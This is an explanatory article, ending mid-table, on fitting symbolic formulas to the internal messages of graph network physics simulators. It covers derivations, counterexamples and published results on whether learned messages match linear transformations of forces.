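# Symbolic regression on the internal messages of graph network simulators

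## What is a graph network simulator, and what does it mean to fit an equation to its parts?

A graph network simulator is a neural network that predicts the motion of a group of bodies by processing them in pairs. For each ordered pair, it computes a list of numbers called a message. It adds up the messages that arrive at each body and turns each total into a prediction, usually of that body's acceleration. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* and used them to simulate water, sand and a viscous "goop", with up to 20,000 particles in a scene. The design is still in use. *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators* (2025), for example, is an attempt to make such simulators work on new materials.

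Messages closely resemble forces. In Newton's mechanics, each body also receives one vector from every other body, and the sum of those vectors determines its acceleration. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained small graph networks on simulated gravity and on a simulated string, then compared the messages with the true forces. They also fitted a short algebraic formula to the part of the network that produces the messages, using symbolic regression, which searches for the form of a formula as well as its constants. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extended the work to electric charges, several kinds of spring, and dark matter.

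### One prediction for three bodies

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them, called edges. Three bodies moving in a plane can be represented as a graph in which each body is a node and each ordered pair of bodies is an edge. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which repeats and extends the experiments, describes each body by six numbers: two coordinates, two velocity components, a charge and a mass.

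In the equations below, the letter **v** stands for this whole list of six numbers, not for the velocity alone.

Three bodies make six ordered pairs, and *n* bodies make *n*(*n* − 1). In each pair one body is the sender and the other the receiver. The message function, φ^e, takes twelve numbers, the receiver's six and the sender's six, and outputs the message. The designer chooses how many numbers a message contains. Let it be two, and suppose that body 1 receives (0.4, −0.1) from body 2 and (−0.1, 0.3) from body 3. The network adds these component by component and gets (0.3, 0.2). The node function, φ^v, takes that sum together with body 1's own six numbers and outputs two numbers, the predicted acceleration of body 1 along *x* and along *y*. The same two functions then do the same work for bodies 2 and 3. In symbols:

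$$\mathbf{e}_k = \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_{r_k}, \mathbf{v}_{s_k}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\; \sum_{r_k = i} \mathbf{e}_k\Big)$$

*k* indexes the pairs, *r_k* and *s_k* are the receiver and sender of pair *k*, and the sum runs over every pair whose receiver is body *i*. The hat marks a prediction. Both functions are ordinary small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 300 units in the 2020 experiments.

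The sum is the same in any order, so relabelling the bodies doesn't change the result. It can also take any number of terms, so a network trained on six bodies will run on twelve. A plain neural network that took all the states as one long list would have neither property. In the worst case, according to *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), it would have to learn each of the *n*! possible orderings of *n* bodies separately.

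To turn accelerations into a trajectory, the simulator multiplies each acceleration by a short time step to update the velocity, uses the velocity to update the position, and repeats. The fluid and sand simulators of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues exchange messages for several rounds before making a prediction, whereas the networks that Cranmer and the later researchers compared with forces use a single round. The number of rounds affects how a message can be interpreted. In a single round, each message depends only on two bodies. From the second round on, the sender's node already contains contributions from its neighbours, so the message depends on them too.

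### What the training data contain

The network starts with random weights. Its training examples are snapshots from a conventional simulator: the states of all the bodies at one instant, and their accelerations at that instant. The training program compares predicted with true accelerations by the mean absolute error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\mathbf{a}_i - \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i\right|,$$

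and adjusts the weights of φ^e and φ^v together to reduce it. This works because every step is differentiable, so the program can trace an error in the acceleration back through the node function and the sum to the message function. Cranmer and colleagues also shifted all the bodies of a snapshot by the same random amount, which leaves the accelerations unchanged and supplies extra examples for free.

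The conventional simulator computes the forces between bodies to get their accelerations, but these examples give the network only the accelerations. Some versions of the experiment add a penalty on large messages, which doesn't use the forces either. In a system of four bodies, each body's acceleration constrains only the total of the three forces on it, and infinitely many sets of three vectors have the same total. But the same message function has to produce workable totals across a very large number of different arrangements, which narrows the possibilities.

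### The Newtonian reading

The design resembled mechanics from the start. In *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) wanted a network that would do the job of a physics engine, the program that moves objects in games and animations. Their own engine computed a force for every interaction, summed the forces on each object and divided by the object's mass. Their network applied one learned function to each relation, summed the results for each object and applied a second learned function to each object. Trained on six gravitating bodies to predict the next velocity, it reached a mean squared error of 0.25. A plain neural network had an error of 79, barely below the 82 from assuming constant velocities.

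Each interaction in that network produced 50 numbers, although the final output had only two. Battaglia and colleagues judged the network by its predictions and did not compare the 50 numbers with forces.

Two years later, *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* generalised the design into the graph network and introduced the notation used above. Like the interaction network, the graph network can take in attributes of an edge, such as the stiffness of a spring. It can also include a third function that computes properties of the whole system, such as its energy. The force experiments use neither. One of the paper's examples is a set of planets whose future states follow the formula *f*(x_i, Σ_j *g*(x_i, x_j)), where *g* "could compute the force" of planet *j* on planet *i*.

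| Graph network | Newtonian mechanics |
|---|---|
| message from sender to receiver | force of one body on another |
| sum of the messages at a receiver | net force (superposition) |
| node function | division of the net force by the receiver's mass |

The architecture allows this correspondence but does not require it. Cranmer and colleagues describe their own diagram of it as "purely for explanatory purposes". A message may have 100 components, while a force in the plane has two. Newton's third law, by which two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, is not built in, because the message from body 1 to body 2 and the message from 2 to 1 are separate outputs with no constraint relating them. The node function also doesn't have to be just a division by mass. If every message were twice the force, a node function that halved the sum before dividing by mass would give the same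 accelerations, so the two networks would have the same training error. The message function could also do the division by mass itself.

A more troublesome possibility is that the message contains no force at all. Given enough components, the message function could copy each sender's mass and position into the message, using different slots for each sender, and leave the node function to calculate the forces and add them. Cranmer and colleagues called this a way to "cheat" in their 2019 paper. The predictions might be excellent for the number of bodies in the training data, but the messages would not reveal the force law. Accurate predictions therefore don't show what the messages contain, so the researchers had to examine the messages themselves.

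### Linear transformations and R²

What they looked for was not an exact copy of the force but a linear transformation of it. A linear transformation of a two-dimensional vector multiplies the components by fixed numbers and adds the results. For a force with components *f_x* and *f_y*, one example is

$$e_1 = 2f_x + f_y, \qquad e_2 = f_x - f_y.$$

A force of (3, 1) becomes the message (7, 2), and the force can be recovered from the message using *f_x* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/3 and *f_y* = (*e*₁ − 2*e*₂)/3. Rotating a vector, stretching it and reversing its sign are also linear transformations that can be undone.

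Applying a linear transformation to two forces and adding the results gives the same answer as adding the forces first and transforming the total. A network can therefore sum transformed forces just as well as true ones, provided that its node function undoes the transformation at the end. Squaring each component would not preserve sums in this way. This shows that a message can be linear in the force, but whether it must be requires a separate argument.

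The 2019 paper contains a real instance. Cranmer and colleagues simulated bodies in the plane that attract each other with a strength proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is their distance, and gave the network messages of length two. Per unit of the receiver's mass, the true pull has the components *f_x* = *m*₂Δ*x*/*r*² and *f_y* = *m*₂Δ*y*/*r*², with *m*₂ the sender's mass and Δ*x*, Δ*y* the separation. The formula they extracted for the first message component was

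$$e_1 = \frac{0.46\,m_2\Delta y - 1.55\,m_2\Delta x}{r^2},$$

which is −1.55*f_x* + 0.46*f_y*. The numbers 0.46 and −1.55 have no physical meaning. They describe the particular set of axes on which this network happened to settle.

To measure how close a message component comes to such a mixture, the researchers fit the best one and compute R², the share of the component's variance that the fit explains:

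$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (e - \hat{e})^2}{\sum (e - \bar{e})^2},$$

where *ê* is the fitted value and *ē* the average. Suppose four pairs of bodies have forces of size 1 pointing right, up, down and left, and that one message component takes the values 7, 1, −3 and −5. The best linear fit is 6*f_x* + 2*f_y*, which gives 6, 2, −2 and −6. Each value is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances of the four values from their average, which is zero, add up to 84. R² is 1 − 4/84, or about 0.95. A value of 1 would mean that the component is exactly a linear mixture of force components, and a value near 0 that no such mixture accounts for it. In the 2020 experiments R² ranged over the whole scale, from 0.000 to 1.000, depending on the force law and on how the researchers had constrained the messages.

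A high R² for each component does not guarantee that the force can be recovered, because two components can both follow the same direction and leave out the other. Tan and colleagues found something like this in a spring simulation, where the formulas for one network's two most important components both contained Δ*y* but not Δ*x*.

### Symbolic regression

A more basic limit of R² is that computing it requires knowing the true force, which symbolic regression does not. Ordinary regression finds the constants in a formula someone has chosen, such as a straight line, whereas symbolic regression tries many formulas and finds the constants of each. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) uses the example of a force *F* that depends on two charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ and the distance *r* between them, with an unknown constant *k*. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine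 Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, compares the method to Kepler's search through Tycho Brahe's observations, which led to the rule that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius.

The search programs in these experiments store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The tree for *q*₁*q*₂/*r*² is:

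```
          ÷
        /   \
       ×     ×
      / \   / \
    q₁  q₂ r   r
```

It has seven nodes, so its complexity is 7 under the default rule of Cranmer's program, PySR. Multiplying the whole expression by a constant *k* adds two nodes, the constant and another multiplication sign, and raises the complexity to 9. Users can give nodes different weights. In the 2020 experiments, an exponential or a logarithm counted three times as much as a plus sign.

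Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a formula, because a longer one can nearly always fit a little better, if only by following noise. The programs therefore return a list with the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. For a 1/*r* force in the plane, Cranmer and colleagues obtained −34.8Δ*x*/*r*² at complexity 8, with a mean absolute error of about 31. At complexity 16, the formula was (4.59*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*², with an error of 0.47. Adding six more units of complexity reduced the error only to 0.38. The formula at complexity 16 has the form of the true law and is the sensible choice, and the researchers used a numerical score to choose it automatically.

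Cranmer and colleagues tried running the search directly on positions and accelerations, without a neural network, for six bodies under a 1/*r*² force. For the acceleration of body 2, the search returned a formula that used the coordinates of bodies 1, 4 and 6 but left out all masses and the position of body 2 itself, and it fitted badly. The size of the search explains much of the failure. Suppose the message function and the node function each have a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both at once involves 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately involves only 2 × 10⁹ candidates.

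The separate searches are possible because the trained network supplies values for the message, which no one has observed. The researchers run the network on a sample of pairs (5,000 examples in the 2020 work) and record the inputs and outputs of φ^e. They replace the raw positions with Δ*x*, Δ*y* and *r* to make the search easier, then look for a formula that computes the outputs from the inputs. They can treat φ^v in the same way, substitute both formulas for the neural functions and refit the constants to the original data. Until that refit, the formula describes what the network computes, which may differ from what the bodies do. If the message function is wrong for bodies that come very close together, a formula that matches it will be wrong there too.

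## Why would a message have to be a linear transformation of a force?

A network can sum linearly transformed forces as well as it can sum the forces themselves. In 2019 Cranmer and colleagues argued that, under certain conditions, the messages of a network that predicts perfectly must be linear transformations of the forces. They called their argument a "non-rigorous proof-like demonstration". Cranmer and colleagues repeated it in 2020 as a "rough mathematical explanation", and in 2026 Tan and colleagues wrote out the intermediate steps. This argument is the main theoretical reason to expect forces inside a network whose training data contain none.

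### The argument line by line

Take one receiver, body *i*, and hold its state fixed. Ignore its mass for now, so that its acceleration equals the net force on it, which is the sum of the forces from the separate senders. Suppose the network predicts this sum perfectly, however many senders there are. Then

$$\phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\; \sum_k \mathbf{e}_k\Big) = \sum_k \mathbf{f}_k,$$

where **e**_k is the message from sender *k* and **f**_k the force it exerts. If there is only one sender, each sum has a single term:

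$$\phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_k) = \mathbf{f}_k.$$

So the node function turns a single message into the corresponding force. Replacing each force in the first equation by this expression gives

$$\phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\; \sum_k \mathbf{e}_k\Big) = \sum_k \phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_k).$$

For two messages **a** and **b**, this means that φ^v(v_i, **a** + **b**) equals φ^v(v_i, **a**) + φ^v(v_i, **b**). Mathematicians call such a function additive. Cranmer and colleagues conclude that the node function is a linear transformation of the summed message. If messages are as long as forces, they add, it has an inverse, so

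$$\mathbf{e}_k = \big(\phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \cdot)\big)^{-1}(\mathbf{f}_k).$$

The inverse of a linear transformation is also linear, which makes the message a linear transformation of the force.

### From additive to linear

Additivity is slightly weaker than linearity. If *g*(**e**) stands for φ^v(v_i, **e**), additivity gives *g*(2**e**) = *g*(**e** + **e**) = 2*g*(**e**), and because **e** is the sum of two copies of **e**/2, *g*(**e**/2) = *g*(**e**)/2. The same reasoning covers every fraction but not multiples such as √2. In 1905 Georg Hamel proved that some additive functions aren't linear, though they are so erratic that their graphs come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. Any continuous additive function is linear, and the networks in these experiments are continuous because they use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

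A more serious problem is that the equations apply only to messages the message function produces. If those messages all lie on a curve, the node function can be additive for every pair of them without being linear, as in the cubic force example below.

If the messages fill a region of their space, the conclusion does follow. Each message must then correspond to exactly one force. Otherwise, exchanging one sender for another with the same message but a different force would change the true total and leave the prediction as it was. Now pick two messages **a** and **b** from the region, and change them to **a** + **d** and **b** − **d**. Their sum is the same as before, so the net force must be the same too. The force gained in going from **a** to **a** + **d** therefore equals the force lost in going from **b** to **b** − **d**. Since this is true wherever **a** and **b** lie, a given step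 in the message always produces the same step in the force. A continuous function with that property has the form

$$\mathbf{f} = A\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{c},$$

with *A* a fixed table of numbers and **c** a fixed vector.

The condition holds automatically when messages have as many components as the force. The forces on a body in the plane vary in both strength and direction, so they cover a two-dimensional region. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which cannot map a curve onto such a region. For the node function to produce all those forces from two-component messages, the messages must therefore cover a two-dimensional region too.

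The same fact fills a gap in the last step of the derivation. Tan and colleagues state that the node function is invertible when message and output have the same length, but equal length does not guarantee an inverse. For example, the transformation that turns (*e*₁, *e*₂) into (*e*₁, *e*₁) keeps the length the same but has no inverse. However, its outputs all lie on one line and the forces on a body do not, so a network that used it would predict badly.

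### A fixed number of bodies

No training set in these papers satisfies the premise "for any number of bodies". Cranmer and colleagues trained on six gravitating bodies in 2019 and on four or eight bodies in 2020, and Tan and colleagues trained on four. Every body had more than one sender, so no training data supports the single-sender equation.

The argument with **a** + **d** and **b** − **d** doesn't need that equation. It works for any fixed number of senders of two or more, but leaves the constant **c** undetermined. Suppose a body has three senders and each message is the force plus (5, 5). The messages sum to (15, 15) more than the net force, the node function subtracts (15, 15), and the prediction is exact. If a fourth sender is added, the node function still subtracts (15, 15), so the prediction is off by (5, 5).

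Such an offset barely affects the interpretation, because the message still varies linearly with the force. Cranmer and colleagues allowed for it by including a free constant in the formulas they expected to find. The constant can be small. In one spring formula from Tan and colleagues, for a network with messages of length two, it was 0.03, compared with coefficients of 0.89 and 1.86 on the two coordinates.

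Training on several numbers of bodies would not necessarily remove the offset. If forces act along a line and are all smaller than 1 in size, each message could equal the force plus 100. Two senders would then give a sum between 198 and 202, and three would give one between 297 and 303. The node function can therefore compute the number of senders from the sum and subtract 100 for each. This is exact for up to 50 senders. The ranges for 50 and 51 senders overlap, so some sums could come from either number.

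### A different transformation for each receiver

The derivation holds the receiver's state fixed, so the linear transformation can differ from one receiver to the next. The 2020 paper includes this qualification by describing φ^v as linear "conditioned on" v_i. The receiver's mass, left out so far, is the mildest example of this dependence, since either the message function or the node function can divide by it.

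Other cases would be much harder to detect. Suppose the message function rotates every force by an angle that depends on the receiver's position, and the node function rotates the sum back, so every prediction is exact. For a receiver whose angle is 0°, the first message component is *f_x*. At 90° it is −*f_y*, and at 180° it is −*f_x*. The R² test fits one linear mixture to the messages of all receivers together. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, the opposite signs cancel and R² is near 0, even though each message contains the whole force.

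The argument therefore doesn't imply a high R² across receivers. When an experiment finds one, the network has learned roughly the same transformation for every receiver, and the reason must lie in the training. A likely reason is that if the rotation varied between receivers, the message function and the node function would have to learn matching rotations, with no gain in accuracy. The random shifts that the researchers applied to all positions would make this even harder, because the two functions would have to agree over a much wider range of coordinates.

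### Predictions that are only nearly perfect

No trained network predicts perfectly, so *g* may be only approximately additive. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that if *g* is continuous and *g*(**a** + **b**) never differs from *g*(**a**) + *g*(**b**) by more than ε, then some linear function stays within ε of *g* everywhere. If the network's error is at most δ for one sender and also for two, then *g*(**a**), *g*(**b**) and *g*(**a** + **b**) are each within δ of the correct force. Additivity then fails by at most 3δ, so the node function is within 3δ of a linear one.

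Real networks don't quite meet the conditions of the theorem. The theorem assumes a limit on the largest error, for messages of every size, whereas training reduces the average error over the messages that occur. For networks with messages of length two, Tan and colleagues found mean absolute errors of 0.16 for springs and 0.25 for a 1/*r* force, or 2 to 3 per cent of the standard deviation in each dataset. For charges and for a 1/*r*² force, the errors were about 8 per cent. A 1/*r*² force becomes very large when two bodies nearly touch, so a few close encounters can have very large errors without raising the average much. If the messages depart from linearity, these close encounters are a likely place for it.

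### A message that is a code

The argument so far relies on messages filling the message space, which short messages always do. The following example shows what can happen when messages have more components than the force.

Let the bodies lie on a line, and let a sender at position *x* exert a force of *x*³ on the receiver. The force is one number, but the message has two: (*x*, *x*²). Call the sums of the two components *s*₁ and *s*₂. For senders at *x*₁ and *x*₂,

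$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2.$$

Squaring *s*₁ and subtracting *s*₂ leaves 2*x*₁*x*₂, so the sums determine the product of the positions. The total force follows:

$$x_1^3 + x_2^3 = s_1^3 - 3x_1x_2\,s_1 = \frac{3s_1s_2 - s_1^3}{2}.$$

A node function that computes the expression on the right is exact for any one or two senders. For three senders, the error is always three times the product of their positions.

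| Positions of the senders | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Predicted force | True force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 14 | 18 | 36 |
| 0, 4, 5 | 9 | 41 | 189 | 189 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 9 | 41 | 189 | 225 |

No other node function would solve the problem. Senders at 0, 4 and 5 give the same sums as senders at 1, 2 and 6, but the true forces are 189 and 225, respectively, and a function of the sums must return the same value in both cases.

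With up to two senders, this network meets every condition in the derivation: it predicts perfectly, its node function is continuous, and its output for two messages is the sum of the outputs for each. Yet the node function is cubic. The derivation fails because the messages (*x*, *x*²) all lie on a parabola, so one message cannot be changed by **d** and the other by −**d** in an arbitrary direction.

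These messages encode the senders' positions. The node function can recover both positions from the sums as (*s*₁ ± √(2*s*₂ − *s*₁²))/2, which gives 2 and 1 for sums of 3 and 5. It could then apply any force law. The messages would be the same if the force were sin *x* instead of *x*³, and symbolic regression on the message function would return *x* and *x*², which correctly describes the function but contains no information about the force law.

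The problem might not show up in R² either. If the positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear fit of the first message component to the force has an R² of 0.84, because *x* and *x*³ rise together. The second component has an R² of 0.

This code can't be used when the message is a single number. If senders transmit only *x*, positions 1 and 2 give the same sum as positions 0 and 3, but the forces are 9 and 27. By the earlier argument, the only continuous one-number messages that work for every pair of positions are multiples of *x*³, possibly with a constant added.

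This is a concrete version of what Cranmer and colleagues called cheating, but without a separate slot for each sender. The message function can't easily reserve such slots, because it is the same for every sender and its input doesn't number them. Powers of the position achieve the same result. The failure with a third sender is also the basis of a test in which the researchers added bodies to systems that a trained network already predicted well.

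### How long a code has to be

Encoding a set by a sum is a subject in its own right. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied functions whose value doesn't depend on the order of their inputs. They proved that if the elements come from a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every such function has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

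A graph network with its receiver held fixed also has this form, with the senders as the elements, φ as the message function and ρ as the node function. For elements that vary continuously, such as positions, Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size.

The proof for countable collections needs only one number per element. If element *c* contributes 4^(−*c*), then elements 1 and 3 add up to 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the digits show which elements are present. This suggests that even a message of one number could encode a complete list of the senders. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2019, writing that a message as short as the force might still contain "an elaborate encoding scheme".

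Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) showed why a neural network can't do this in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*. They proved that a one-number code exists even for finite sets of arbitrary real numbers, but such codes are highly discontinuous. They also proved that if φ and ρ are continuous, the sum needs at least *M* components for the model to represent every continuous function of *M* real numbers.

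Their proof uses the maximum. Suppose the sum is enough to determine the largest element of any set, and that two sets of the same size have equal sums. Their largest elements must then be equal. Removing that element from both sets leaves the remaining sums equal, so the next largest elements are equal too, and so on until every element has been matched. Different sets of the same size must therefore have different sums, and no continuous function can map *M* independent numbers to fewer than *M* without giving two different sets the same output.

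*M* components are also sufficient. Wagstaff and colleagues adapted a construction from Zaheer and colleagues that uses the sums of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on. This extends the code in the cubic example to more senders. The sums determine the elements, and *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) restates the result that the inverse is continuous, so a neural network can approximate it. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) also concludes that a model with fewer than *M* components cannot handle arbitrary functions.

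Each body in a simulation has several properties. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) considers *n* points, each described by *d* numbers. A sum that identifies all of them needs at least *nd* components, and an earlier construction by Nadav Dym and Steven Gortler shows that 2*nd* + 1 are enough. If φ can be tailored to one function with a single output, fewer components might be enough, but Sved and colleagues proved that some functions still need *d*(*n* − 1).

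In the simulations of Tan and colleagues, each body has three senders with six numbers each. A complete code for the senders needs at least 18 components, and 37 are sufficient. With eight bodies there are seven senders, and the figures become 42 and 85. A standard network has messages of 100 numbers, which is enough to transmit the full state of every sender, so the node function could compute all the physics. Two numbers are far too few for that, but a network with messages of this size can still predict the motion, because the lower limits apply to arbitrary functions and a sum of forces is an easy one. Wagstaff and colleagues make the same point about the mean, which needs far fewer components than there are elements.

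An experiment by Wagstaff and colleagues suggests that the limits are less sharp in practice. They trained networks to predict the median of a set of numbers, varying the size of the set and the length of the code. Longer codes reduced the error only up to a certain length, which grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set but stayed below it. The networks had learned to estimate the median for the kind of data they were trained on, which takes less information than computing it exactly for any set. A graph network might likewise manage with an approximate code shorter than the theory requires, so a message only slightly longer than the force is not necessarily a linear transformation of it.

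A long message can also contain the force exactly and still have a low R². Take a force *f* along a line and let each sender's message be (*f* + *u*, *u*), where *u* is some large quantity unrelated to the force, such as 50 times the sender's velocity. The node function subtracts the sum of the second components from the sum of the first and gets the exact net force, for any number of senders. This subtraction is linear, as the derivation requires, but it has no inverse because it turns two numbers into one. Because *u* is so much larger than *f*, R² is close to 0 for both components. A low R² in a standard network could therefore mean that the messages encode the senders' states, or that they contain the force mixed with quantities that cancel later. Extra bodies would spoil the predictions only in the first case.

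## Do messages match forces when their length is set in advance?

When Cranmer and colleagues gave messages as many components as the force, the messages were close to linear transformations of the force in every system for which they published a comparison. Messages with 100 components were not, although the networks that used them predicted the motion about as well. The first result is strong, but the second is harder to interpret because the researchers tested whether forces predict messages, not whether messages predict forces.

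### The 2019 experiment

In 2019 Cranmer and colleagues simulated bodies that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/*r* or 1/*r*² in two dimensions, and 1/*r*² in three. They also simulated a string hanging in two dimensions. They set up 100,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps each, with random masses and starting conditions. Each gravitating system had six bodies. The string had ten nodes, the two end nodes were fixed, and the forces between nodes grew as *r*².

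The messages had two components in two-dimensional simulations and three in three-dimensional ones. The message function and the node function each had three hidden layers of 128 units. The network learned to predict the change in each body's velocity over one time step.

After training, the researchers ran each network on 1,000 new simulations, recorded all the messages, and fitted each message component as a linear combination of the true force components. The fit was close for the 1/*r* force, and the paper reports similar linear relations for the other systems. Symbolic regression on the first message component gave roughly the same combination without using the true force, so the match is unlikely to be an artefact of the fit.

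The derivation assumes that a node's acceleration comes only from forces between pairs of nodes. This is not quite true of the string, because gravity also pulls every node downwards. The linear relation still held, probably because the node function can add a constant.

### Adding bodies

A second test in the same paper doesn't require knowing the force. Cranmer and colleagues trained networks with various message lengths on the three-dimensional 1/*r*² force, some with six bodies and some with four, and then changed the number of bodies to see whether long messages are codes that fail when bodies are added.

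As the researchers added bodies, errors grew sharply in networks with messages longer than three. Networks with messages of length two or three performed better. The researchers write that the long-message networks had presumably "cheated" slightly by dividing the force calculation between the message function and the node function.

Some increase in error is normal even when messages are forces. With six bodies, each body receives messages from five senders, and with twelve it receives them from eleven. If each message has a small error, the total error grows by a factor of about 1.5 when the errors are independent and 2.2 when they all point the same way. Only a larger increase suggests that the network's method depends on the number of bodies.

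Even a large increase doesn't prove that the messages are a code. The node function has been fitted only to sums of five messages, and sums of eleven may lie far outside that range. If the messages contain the force mixed with a quantity that the node function subtracts, the subtraction may be accurate for the sums in training but wrong for larger ones. The test therefore shows that the long-message networks had not learned a rule that works for any number of bodies, but not what their messages contain.

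A force in space has three components. When messages have length two, their sum has only two components, so the network's predictions for a given receiver lie on a two-dimensional surface and cannot be accurate for every arrangement of the bodies. Cranmer and colleagues describe these messages as a projection of the force. If the third direction is the missing one, for example, the forces (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −2) both become (3, 1). Projections add correctly, so extra bodies need not cause a sudden failure. A network can therefore do well on the test with added bodies even though its messages leave out a whole direction of the force.

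### The 2020 experiment

The 2020 paper covered more force laws and replaced plots with numbers. Cranmer and colleagues simulated six kinds of interaction:

- attraction proportional to 1/*r*
- attraction proportional to 1/*r*²
- electric charges of +1 or −1, with a force proportional to 1/*r*²
- springs with a natural length of 1
- the same springs with damping, which slows the bodies down
- a discontinuous spring force that vanishes when two bodies are less than 2 apart

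They ran each in two and three dimensions, with four and with eight bodies. Each set had 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps. They drew each coordinate and velocity component from a standard normal distribution and the masses from a log-normal one, which produces a few very heavy bodies. They added 0.01 to every distance to keep forces finite when bodies meet.

They used these data to train a standard network, with messages of 100 numbers, and a bottleneck network, with messages of two or three. They also trained networks with long messages and a penalty that favours short ones. To test the predictions, they generated new simulations from a different random seed.

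Comparing messages with forces is straightforward for the bottleneck network because it has one message component for each dimension. The standard network has 100 components, so the researchers chose the two or three that varied most and fitted each with a linear combination of the true force components. The table gives R² for these fits and the mean absolute error of the predicted accelerations.

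| System | R², standard | R², bottleneck | Error, standard | Error, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 49 | 50 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 1/*r*, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| 1/*r*, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 1/*r*², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/*r*², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
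| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The values range from 0.947 to 1.000 for the bottleneck networks and from 0.000 to 0.036 for the standard networks. Symbolic regression recovered the correct force law from the bottleneck network in all eight systems and from the standard network in none.

The high R² values deserve some caution where the force is proportional to 1/*r*². Two bodies 0.1 apart exert about 100 times the force of two bodies 1 apart, and because R² is based on squares, the close pair counts about 10,000 times as much. Unless the fit discounts extreme values, an R² of 0.993 mainly describes close pairs, and the messages between distant bodies could be much less accurate. The spring results don't have this weakness because spring forces stay moderate at short distances.

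### Equal accuracy, different messages

The two networks have nearly the same errors. The bottleneck network has the lower error on five of the eight systems in the table, the standard network on one, and they tie on two. The largest relative difference, for charges in three dimensions, is about 20 per cent. For springs in two dimensions, the errors are 0.047 and 0.046, but R² is 0.032 for one network and 1.000 for the other.

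The paper reports errors but no R² values for the damped and discontinuous springs. The standard network had the lower error in three of the four cases, but the paper gives no spread over repeated trainings, so differences this small may be chance. The errors alone can't be used to tell which network's messages resemble forces.

Training does not penalize the standard network for using more message components than it needs or for mixing the force with other quantities. The bottleneck network's messages have too few components for such mixtures, and the force is simple enough that this restriction reduces accuracy little, if at all.

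In 2026 Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison in the plane with four bodies and networks of three hidden layers.

| System | Error, standard | Error, bottleneck | Standard message components with the right formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 18.20 | 19.12 | 0 of 2 |
| 1/*r* | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |
| 1/*r*² | 24.07 | 25.25 | 1 of 2 |
| Springs | 0.24 | 0.16 | 2 of 2 |

The errors were again close, except for springs, where the standard network's error was about 1.5 times the bottleneck network's. Even among standard networks, accuracy was a poor guide to whether the messages were readable. Only for springs did both of the standard network's examined components have the right form, although both contained only Δ*y*. For charges, the standard network was slightly more accurate than the bottleneck network, but neither of its components gave the force law.

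The partial successes also contradict the complete failure reported in 2020. Tan and colleagues used a deeper network and selected components with their own measure of importance, and either change might be responsible. The difference could also be due to chance. Training doesn't favour any particular use of the 100 components, so two standard networks that start from different random weights may well arrange their messages differently. Tan and colleagues published no R² values, so it is unclear whether the linear fits would have improved too.

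### The direction of the regression

The R² in the 2020 table comes from predicting a message component *e_j* from the force **f**:

$$e_j \approx \mathbf{a}_j \cdot \mathbf{f} + b_j.$$

The reverse fit would predict the force from the whole message **e**:

$$\mathbf{f} \approx W\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{c}.$$

*W* is a table of fitted weights, with one row for each force component and one column for each message component. The first fit tests whether a message component consists only of force, and the second tests whether a linear formula can recover the force from the message.

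An example with four pairs of bodies shows how much the answers can differ. The message is again (*f* + *u*, *u*), where *u* is a large quantity unrelated to the force *f*.

| *f* | *u* | *e*₁ = *f* + *u* | *e*₂ = *u* | *e*₁ − *e*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| −1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 1 | −10 | −9 | −10 | 1 |
| −1 | −10 | −11 | −10 | −1 |

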